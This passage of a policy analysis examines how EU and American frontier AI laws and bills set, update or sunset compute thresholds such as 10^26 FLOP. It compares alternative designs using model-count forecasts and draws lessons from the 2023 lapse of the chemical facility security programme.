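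The Commission could rely less on compute without a new law, because Article 51 also lets it add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. For instance, it could keep the compute threshold for deciding who must notify and use published benchmark scores to decide which exemptions to grant. Abolishing the compute presumption would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, since the Commission can amend the threshold but not remove it.

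## How do American frontier AI laws and bills update or end their thresholds?

The EU lets its executive change the AI Act's compute threshold, but American legislatures have mostly kept that decision for themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI bills with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, and the main federal bills use it too. If the figure goes out of date, each legislature will have to change it separately. Two of the federal proposals set an expiry date.

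### The state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have initially fixed compute and cost thresholds in the statute, then let a state agency set the compute figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute. It requires yearly recommendations on whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can act on them.

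According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, closely resemble SB 53. Under all three, compute alone determines who is a "frontier developer". These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only "large frontier developers", defined by high revenue as well as compute, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A federal draft that largely follows these definitions sets the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

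The revenue test keeps cheaper computing from bringing start-ups under the heaviest duties. If falling prices let a company with $20 million in revenue train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to file release and incident reports but not publish a risk plan. If its revenue later passed $500 million, it would have to publish the plan too, even if its model was by then far behind the frontier.

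New York also lets officials make rules under its act. The Future of Privacy Forum compares this to a power in the federal draft that covers matters such as when a model change is big enough to require a new report. Its comparison mentions no expiry date in any of the three state laws.

The states differ more in what they require than in whom they cover. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require developers to keep their ownership filings up to date, and Illinois requires independent audits. Developers already subject to California's SB 53 have therefore faced more duties as other states legislated, although the threshold stayed the same.

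A Utah bill would have used the threshold for child protection. HB 286, which Representative Doug Fiefia proposed in 2026, also applied to developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the largest developers would have had to publish child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Such a chatbot could run on a much smaller model, so training compute is a poor way to choose which companies must protect children. The White House opposed the bill, and it died in the state Senate.

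Utah has also had to decide whether to renew an AI law. The state's 2024 law has no compute trigger and mainly requires businesses to disclose their use of AI to customers. In 2025, near the law's repeal date, the legislature extended and narrowed it. Supporters of sunset clauses hope for this result, though legislators may have had other reasons to narrow the law.

Colorado shows that such reasons can be enough. In May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the state rewrote the act while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Neither law specifically targets frontier developers, so the two cases are weak evidence of how a legislature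 would treat a compute threshold.

### Seven years, and a plan for what comes next

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

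Unlike the state laws, the bill has no revenue test. It defines developers to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered model for commercial use. A small company that adapts a freely available model could therefore fall under the bill without doing a large training run.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, with a higher or lower threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The president could veto that resolution, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law.

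The threshold could easily remain at 10^26 for all seven years of the programme. If recent trends continued, the largest training run at the end of the programme would use about 16,000 times as much compute as the largest at the start, and a run that initially cost $70 million would cost about $6 million.

The programme would end seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". The duties to take part and to supply materials, and the ban on releasing a model without complying, are in a different section, which has no expiry date. A court would probably decide that these end with the programme, since nobody can take part in a programme that no longer exists. But the bill leaves this unclear, and it doesn't require the department to return or destroy the code and model weights it has collected.

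The secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system of oversight within 360 days of enactment. The department has up to 90 days to set up the programme, so the first plan might draw on only about nine months of testing. The plan must recommend licensing requirements and certification procedures, and outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud use. It must also suggest any new office, agency or funding a permanent system would need. The secretary must update the plan at least once a year.

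The bill therefore sets an expiry date but also requires a plan for expansion. As the seven years run out, Congress will have to pass a new bill or lose the programme, and it will already have received about half a dozen versions of a plan for a wider one. The bill doesn't require anyone to plan a smaller programme or explain how to close it down. The department wouldn't formally write the renewal bill, but whoever did could take much of it from the department's plan.

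Monitoring cloud use would also affect many more people than the testing programme does. Like the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal, it might mean collecting information about every customer, including universities and small companies that never train a frontier model, to find the few that do.

The plan may still be useful. If the tests reveal serious dangers, Congress will need a detailed response, and the bill requires the secretary to draw on the test results. Yearly reports would also give members much more information than most of them had about the phone records programme under section 215. But the testing would be classified, so outside experts might be unable to check the department's conclusions.

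### What expires under the Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a U.S. House discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It became known for its preemption of state laws, which federal law would override for three years. It also sets a three-year limit on most of its federal duties.

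| Part of the draft | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Section 111 | Requires published risk plans, release reports and incident reports | After three years |
| Section 112 | Requires audits every six months by licensed independent organisations | After three years |
| Section 121 | Stops states from regulating how companies develop AI models | After three years |
| Section 102 | Creates a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the system | After three years |
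| Section 113 | Protects employees who report violations of federal AI law | No end date |

Even the whistleblower protection would lose some of its value if the other sections expired, because it covers reports of violations of federal law and there would be fewer federal AI duties to violate.

Only Congress could change the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could write rules on matters such as the format of reports and which model changes count as substantial, but only for the same three years. From January 2028, the center's director would send Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions. Under the draft, a company would also need annual revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer and above $500 million to count as a large frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore avoid the duties, however much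 compute it used.

The three-year period would give Congress little evidence to consider at renewal. If the draft became law on 1 February 2027, large developers would have until 1 February 2028 to publish their risk plans and arrange their first audits, and the whole system would expire on 1 February 2030. The director's first report, due on 1 January 2028, would arrive before most of the duties had begun. The second would cover less than a year under those duties, and the third would be due only a month before expiry. By then each large developer should have had about four audits, but Congress might have to start work on a renewal bill after only two.

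The center that was supposed to collect this evidence would close on the same day unless Congress extended it.

### Renewing the duties and the preemption

The draft would stop states from enforcing their laws but would not repeal those laws, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would presumably apply again if the preemption lapsed. Developers would then be free of the federal audits but would have to comply with several state laws, including the Illinois audit requirement.

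This may give developers more reason to fear the deadline than supporters of strict rules have. Companies would lose a single set of national rules, while supporters of strict rules would still have some safety rules in the states. These supporters could offer another few years of preemption in exchange for tougher federal duties. The expiry date would then help widen what the law requires, even if the number of covered developers stayed the same.

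Each section has its own expiry clause, so Congress could also renew one without the other. It could renew the preemption and let the federal duties lapse, which would free developers from both the federal duties and the state laws on model development. Or it could renew the duties and let the preemption lapse, which would give the states their powers back. Congress made a similar choice in 1953, when it renewed only part of the Defense Production Act.

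The preemption is also much broader than the federal duties, which would apply only to models above 10^26 operations. States could not specifically regulate the development of "any artificial intelligence model". For three years, smaller models could therefore fall outside both the state laws and the federal duties that replace them. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI after its release.

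### Is three years too short or too long?

The 2026 draft's preemption was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The 2026 draft also offered federal safety rules in return for preemption and left states free to regulate the use of AI.

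Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. Many companies want preemption because complying with different state laws is complicated, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trump administration officials have also sought it to encourage innovation.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates the benefit to the federal government at about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate would still overstate the benefit of the draft, which would override only some state laws and only for three years.

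Under Gersen's calculation of the value of temporary laws, a group that values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the year before would value three years of preemption at about 27 percent of permanent preemption. Companies gain much less from the temporary version, but states also give up much less, so a compromise should be easier to reach if nobody expects a renewal. If states think Congress will keep extending the preemption, they have reason to fight it almost as hard as they would fight permanent preemption.

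In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, warning that technology companies would use it in court to attack state laws. The risk seems real, because many state AI laws don't clearly separate developing a model from selling or using it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

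Fiefia, the sponsor of the failed Utah bill, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He feared that states would be unable to respond to new risks. The largest training run could grow 64-fold in that time, which supports his argument. The same argument applies to the federal threshold, which would also stay fixed for three years.

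At the same event, Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, offered an alternative to a time limit. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, which would give states less reason to keep their own.

### From an expiry date to a power to raise the threshold

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's frontier rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause has no end date, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention one for the federal duties, so the sponsors appear to have dropped the three-year limit.

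The bill instead lets the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security raise the threshold but not lower it. The under secretary would have to review the 10^26-operation threshold at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The same power covers the revenue and spending tests that define two higher tiers of developer. A "large" developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A "very large" developer would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold would have to publish release reports and report incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a risk plan and undergo a yearly compliance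 audit. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the agency couldn't use this power to cover more developers. Coverage could still grow if the threshold stayed at 10^26 operations and more companies passed it. The under secretary would have to consider advances in algorithms but couldn't lower the threshold in response. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring its developer under the act. A mistaken increase might be hard to reverse for the same reason.

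The bill leaves more room to change developers' duties. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for their risk plans, review them every year and update them as necessary. The under secretary could therefore require more of the same developers over time, as the Bureau of Industry and Security could have under its 2024 proposal.

### Orders that expire within weeks

The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates for individual orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

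A final order would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new written finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. Congress would have to receive a copy within three days, and the developer could challenge the renewal in court.

The official who uses this power would also renew it, as a president does with a national emergency. But the finding would explain why a named model is still dangerous, so it would be harder to renew without thinking than a yearly notice about foreign cyberattacks. The developer would also have a strong reason to contest a weak finding. These terms would keep individual restrictions short, but they wouldn't limit how many developers have to file reports, and the secretary's power to issue orders would not expire.

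The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to this section of the bill. A president could still use the Defense Production Act to ask developers for information, since that wouldn't restrict their models.

### Progress in Congress

Eleven bills containing most of the original draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the House could then combine the bills and vote on them in December.

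In late November he still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The new Democratic majorities will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Developers would lose much of the national uniformity they want from the bill, but a lapse of the federal law would change less because the stricter state laws would already be in force.

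The table compares the state laws with the federal proposals, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who may change it | Expiry date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26; revenue test for the heaviest duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | None mentioned | The threshold and duties continue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; revenue test for the heaviest duties | The legislature; officials can make rules under the act | None mentioned | The threshold and duties continue |
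| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26; revenue test for the heaviest duties | The legislature | None mentioned | The threshold and duties continue |
| Utah's 2024 AI law | No compute threshold | Not applicable | A repeal date, extended in 2025 | The law ends |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Congress, by approving the Energy Secretary's proposal or passing a new law | Seven years, for the testing programme | The programme ends; the bill is unclear about the duties |
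| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 and revenue above $50 million | Congress, after yearly recommendations | Three years, for the frontier duties and the preemption | The frontier duties end and state laws apply again |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26; revenue and spending tests for higher tiers | The Commerce Department may raise it; only Congress may lower it | None for the preemption, and none mentioned for the duties | The threshold stays at 10^26; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |

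## Could duties expire when they cover too many developers?

The seven years in S. 2938 and the three years in the Great American AI Act draft are guesses about how long a threshold of 10^26 operations will stay sensible. A legislature could instead end duties when they cover too many developers or models. There are at least five ways to do this, and the EU, California and New York use none of them.

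| Design | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage trigger | The duty ends, or needs a fresh vote, once more than a set number of developers fall under it | A logical possibility; no known proposal |
| Largest runs only | The duty applies only to, say, the ten largest training runs | Used in statistics; no known proposal for a law |
| Frontier-relative threshold | The threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest known run | Proposed |
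| Rising threshold | The threshold goes up each year unless the legislature stops it | Writers have proposed rising thresholds, but there is no known proposal for this automatic version |
| Age limit | Duties for a model end some years after its release | A logical possibility; no known proposal |

Erben and colleagues suggested a frontier-relative threshold in their study for the European Commission. Kumar and Manning estimated how many models such a threshold would cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, uses a 12-month threshold to define frontier AI but acknowledges problems with time-based thresholds in general.

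Epoch AI counts only the largest training runs for some of its statistics. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, but elsewhere Epoch AI uses the top five. A legislature that defined frontier models by rank would also have to pick a number, and there is no obvious reason to prefer ten to five.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI publication Transformer, supports a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as already "intended to rise over time". But under most of the laws and bills that use this threshold, it will rise only if someone decides to raise it.

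### The Kumar and Manning forecast

Kumar and Manning first projected how much computing the world would use for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of 6.3-fold, based on past training runs, and 3.4-fold, from a separate forecast, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work.

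Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of that compute. They let the largest run's share of each year's training compute vary, mostly between 5 and 50 percent. For each size range, they drew models at random until the range's compute ran out, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

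The table gives the median result, with the range that contains 90 percent of the results in brackets.

| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
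| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column hardly changes, which is the best evidence that a frontier-relative threshold would keep coverage small. But it counts only one year's new models, while the other columns count every model released so far. Comparing only new models in 2028 is fairer. Going by the medians, about 34 would pass 10^26 FLOP, and 15 would pass the frontier-relative threshold.

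Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and the actual numbers all fell within its ranges. This is a fairly weak test because they used data from those years to develop the method. The ranges were also wide. For 2021, the method gave a range of 5 to 34 models near the frontier, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from spending on the largest training run instead of total compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and about 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 and 47. Its median projection is 235 by 2030, with 61 in a low scenario and 528 in a high one.

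Epoch AI also projects how many notable models in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute. Its median projection is 11, with 3 in the low scenario and 56 in the high one. A threshold set relative to the largest run would therefore keep coverage small only if few companies can afford to stay near the frontier.

### The latest counts

Epoch AI's latest itemised list stops in mid-2025. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. This fits Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but the list ends too early to check their figures for 2026. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative.

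The 33 models came from about a dozen developers. Duties set to expire once 20 models reached the EU's threshold could already have ended, but a limit of 20 developers would still have been well above the actual count.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish their compute, so larger runs may exist. But the largest runs might also have stopped growing for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason was also a cheaper way to improve them. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

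### Why small coverage and constant capability conflict

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithms have also become more efficient, though estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Suppose compute keeps growing fivefold and efficiency triples each year. The table applies these growth rates to the invented reporting statute, which begins in January 2027 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, when the largest known training run is 10^27 FLOP.

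| Years after the start | Largest run (FLOP) | How far a fixed threshold is below it | Threshold at one tenth of the largest run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10 times | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^27 | 50 times | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1,250 times | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10^31 | about 780,000 times | 7.8 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

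The fixed threshold falls 125 times further behind the frontier in three years and about 78,000 times in seven.

The seven-year figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates yearly growth at between fourfold and sixfold, which compounds to between about 16,000 and 280,000 times over seven years. It also notes that longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and that total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Cost also limits growth. Even if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, as it has since 2023, the run in the table's last row would cost about $1 trillion.

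Because training becomes more efficient, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years after the start would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in January 2027. The equivalent would be 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP under Epoch's lowest estimate of efficiency growth and 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP under its highest.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^28 FLOP in January 2030, just below the frontier-relative threshold, and so owes no reports. Training an equally capable model in January 2027 would have taken 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP, 270 times as much as the largest run at that time. The rule would therefore exempt a model far more capable than those of 2027, even if the legislature was worried about what the 2027 models could do. To keep covering every model as capable as those the rule first covered, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in many more developers.

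*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how more efficient training lets developers with less money reach a given level of performance and lets the richest reach a higher level than before. A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first at the richest developer and later at smaller ones. A threshold that rises with the frontier would help the government find the capability early, but would exempt smaller developers by the time they could reproduce it.

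If duties cover too many developers, the best response is probably to raise the threshold only after testing. An article in Transformer suggests testing every model above the threshold and raising it if none proves dangerous, though it sets aside what to do once dangerous capabilities have spread to smaller models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes using capability tests to recalibrate its threshold, and letting regulators revise it quickly. But thresholds that depend on test results can't be fully automatic, because someone has to decide what counts as dangerous.

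Heim and Koessler add that the right threshold depends on how well society adapts. If defences against misuse keep improving, regulators may be able to stop supervising models of a given capability. If defences fall behind, it could make sense to keep the threshold below the frontier, even though this would burden some developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

To avoid the conflict, some versions of California's SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Such a clause could keep a capable model under the rule after the threshold rises. But a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the clause applied, and compute thresholds are supposed to spare small developers that expense.

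### Ending the duty at the 21st developer

A coverage trigger would directly limit how many developers a duty covers, but nobody could know in advance when it would take effect. If a duty ended once 30 models had passed 10^26 FLOP, it would expire during 2027 on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, by the end of 2026 at the high end of their range, and not until 2028 at the low end.

The trigger would also take effect just as the ability to train powerful models was spreading. Requiring a fresh vote would be less abrupt than ending the duty for everyone. The legislature might have a year to renew the duty, let it lapse or raise the threshold, so the trigger would work like a sunset clause without a fixed date.

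Companies could try to trigger the expiry themselves. Suppose 18 developers fall under a rule that ends when there are more than 20. One of them could set up three subsidiaries and have each train a model just above 10^26 FLOP. Each run would have cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, but if chips keep improving at the recent pace, it would cost about $6 million by 2030. A large company could then end the rule for roughly $20 million. Drafters could prevent this by counting companies under common ownership as one developer, but it would be harder to stop a large company from funding independent start-ups to train such models.

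The ministry could manipulate the count too, by not certifying new developers, and outsiders would struggle to prove the count wrong. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report. Cloud providers' records could help, but some of the largest developers own their data centres.

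Outside researchers could publish their own count of covered developers, but it would be imprecise. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That would be accurate enough to warn a legislature that a trigger was close, but probably not to settle a lawsuit over whether the 21st developer had crossed the threshold.

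### Following the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold depends on the size of the largest training run, not the number of developers, so splitting a company would not change it. The developer of that run knows its size best but has a reason to underreport it. The developer will fall under the rule whatever it reports, but reporting 2 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^28 would halve the threshold and could bring smaller competitors under the rule. If the largest run is abroad, the ministry may have to rely on a press release or an outside estimate.

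Developers also need to know the threshold before they start training. In one approach that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would measure the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and the duties would apply to any model trained during that period that was at least a tenth as large.

If a similar test were applied to Epoch's list, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's compute. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, six exceed that, and they come from five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. These are roughly the developers most legislators seem to have in mind. But if one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and every model now on the list would fall below it, even though those models hadn't changed.

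Covering only the ten largest runs would avoid this problem, since ten models would always remain under the rule. But the ten largest runs on Epoch's list come from only six developers, and three of those runs are Anthropic's. If the aim is to cover ten developers, the law should count only the largest run from each.

A ranking would also need more accurate figures than a simple threshold does. Epoch's estimate for the third-largest run on the list is 1.8 times its estimate for the tenth, which is less than the average error in its benchmark method. A developer in tenth place would have good reason to understate its compute slightly. It might also put off spending on compliance, because a competitor's larger run could push it out of the group.

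### Raising the threshold by default

The compute threshold could rise on a fixed schedule unless the legislature voted to stop it, so the rule would narrow by default. Nobody would need to count developers or measure the largest training run, so splitting a firm or misreporting another company's run would not affect the threshold.

The schedule may raise the threshold too fast. If a law had started in January 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a fivefold yearly increase, the threshold would have reached 5 × 10^26 in January 2026, about the size of the largest known run. In January 2027 it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 and cover no known model. To keep supervising anyone, the legislature would have had to pass a bill to stop the increase, which could fail for the same reasons as a bill to renew an expiring law.

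Raising the threshold more slowly would be safer but would let coverage grow. Setting it in dollars is one way to do this. SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70–100 million. Because chips provide 49 percent more compute per dollar each year, the same budget buys about 3.3 times as much compute after three years. That is much less than the 125-fold growth in the largest run, so more developers would still cross the threshold over time.

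A cost test exempts companies that can't afford large training runs, but it creates accounting problems. A developer that owns its chips might assign a low cost to using them, while a start-up pays the market price. Developers could also spend less by distilling a larger model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an Arizona bill, HB 4098, that would apply to models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and to models distilled from them.

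A higher threshold makes hidden training less likely. Transformer argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. For a fixed threshold, this argument weakens as the cost of reaching it falls to a few million dollars.

### Releasing older models

An age limit would be the simplest design to administer, since release dates are usually public. It would also stop the EU's duties from applying to a model solely because of its compute long after newer models have surpassed it.

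A two-year limit would not reduce coverage by much, though. On Kumar and Manning's median projections, 81 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. About 57 of them will have been released in 2027 or 2028, so the limit would remove fewer than a third. A developer that keeps releasing large models would always be covered. A frontier-relative threshold, set at one tenth of the largest model's training compute, already has a similar effect. If that compute grows fivefold a year, a model that starts as the largest falls below the threshold after about 17 months.

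Age is also a poor guide to safety. Heim and Koessler point out that developers may find better ways to enhance a model after its initial training, so an old model can gain capabilities that nobody saw at release. Developers could exploit the age limit by updating a model heavily while keeping its old name and release date. But if every update reset a model's age, a developer might delay a useful security fix. The law would need to define how large a change makes a new model.

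### Reasoning-time compute

Any of the five designs that counts only training compute will miss the compute that models use to reason before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none ties a duty to this reasoning compute. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model extra compute when it answers.

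OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how this could cause a frontier-relative rule to miss a leading model. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that counted only pre-training and set its threshold at one tenth of Grok-3's compute might therefore have missed GPT-5, even though it was OpenAI's leading model. A rule limited to the ten largest runs could have the same problem.

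A coverage trigger could also become less useful if developers spend their computing power on longer reasoning when models answer questions, instead of on larger training runs. Fewer developers would then cross the training threshold. The rule would look as narrow as the legislature intended, so the trigger would not take effect, even as powerful models appeared outside the rule.

Transformer suggests that regulators could also count the compute used for reasoning. That would be difficult before a model is released because the amount varies with each request. A regulator could set a limit on the compute per answer, or add up all the compute a developer's customers use in a year. The yearly total would mostly measure how popular a model is, and a cloud provider would have to monitor its customers' everyday use of AI to supply the figures. The state would then collect information about far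 more people, even if the rule still covered only a few developers.

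## What is lost when a safety rule lapses?

An expiry date can end a rule that nearly every legislator wants to keep. Renewal takes committee and floor time, and in the US Senate one determined member can make it take more time than is available. This risk is probably the best argument against sunset clauses on safety rules. An American chemical security programme lapsed this way in July 2023, and it resembles a compute-triggered rule more closely than surveillance powers or state licensing boards do.

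### A threshold for chemicals

The Department of Homeland Security created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the sites that held them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was running the programme when it ended. The fullest recent account is *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

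The regulations listed more than 300 chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. Any company that held a listed chemical above its threshold, or planned to, had to tell the agency. Officials then judged whether the site was high-risk, based mainly on the amount and concentration of the chemical. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk.

Only high-risk sites had further duties. They had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for areas such as fences, access and cybersecurity. They also had to check staff and unescorted visitors for terrorist ties. Inspectors visited these sites about every two years and could order corrections.

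Heim and Koessler recommend this sort of first filter for compute rules. The main difference is that chemical thresholds go out of date slowly. A tonne of explosive is as dangerous as it was in 2007, so a renewal had much less to correct than it would with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### One objection

Congress had already renewed the programme four times. On 25 July 2023, two days before it was due to expire, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The next day Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but Rand Paul objected.

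Paul gave his reasons in a floor speech (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023). He complained that the responsible committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked. He thought that companies would protect their plants anyway because insurers insist on it, and that compliance costs kept small competitors out. He offered to let the renewal through if the Senate added his bill to have all new legislation checked for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused to attach an unrelated bill that several committees had doubts about. The Senate left for its August recess and the standards expired.

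Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, but that would have taken floor time in a week when the chamber was debating the annual defence bill. Paul also had a point about the hearings. A sunset clause is meant to make legislators examine a programme, and this deadline led to neither an examination nor a renewal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee also blamed the committee's Republican leaders for starting work on the bill too late.

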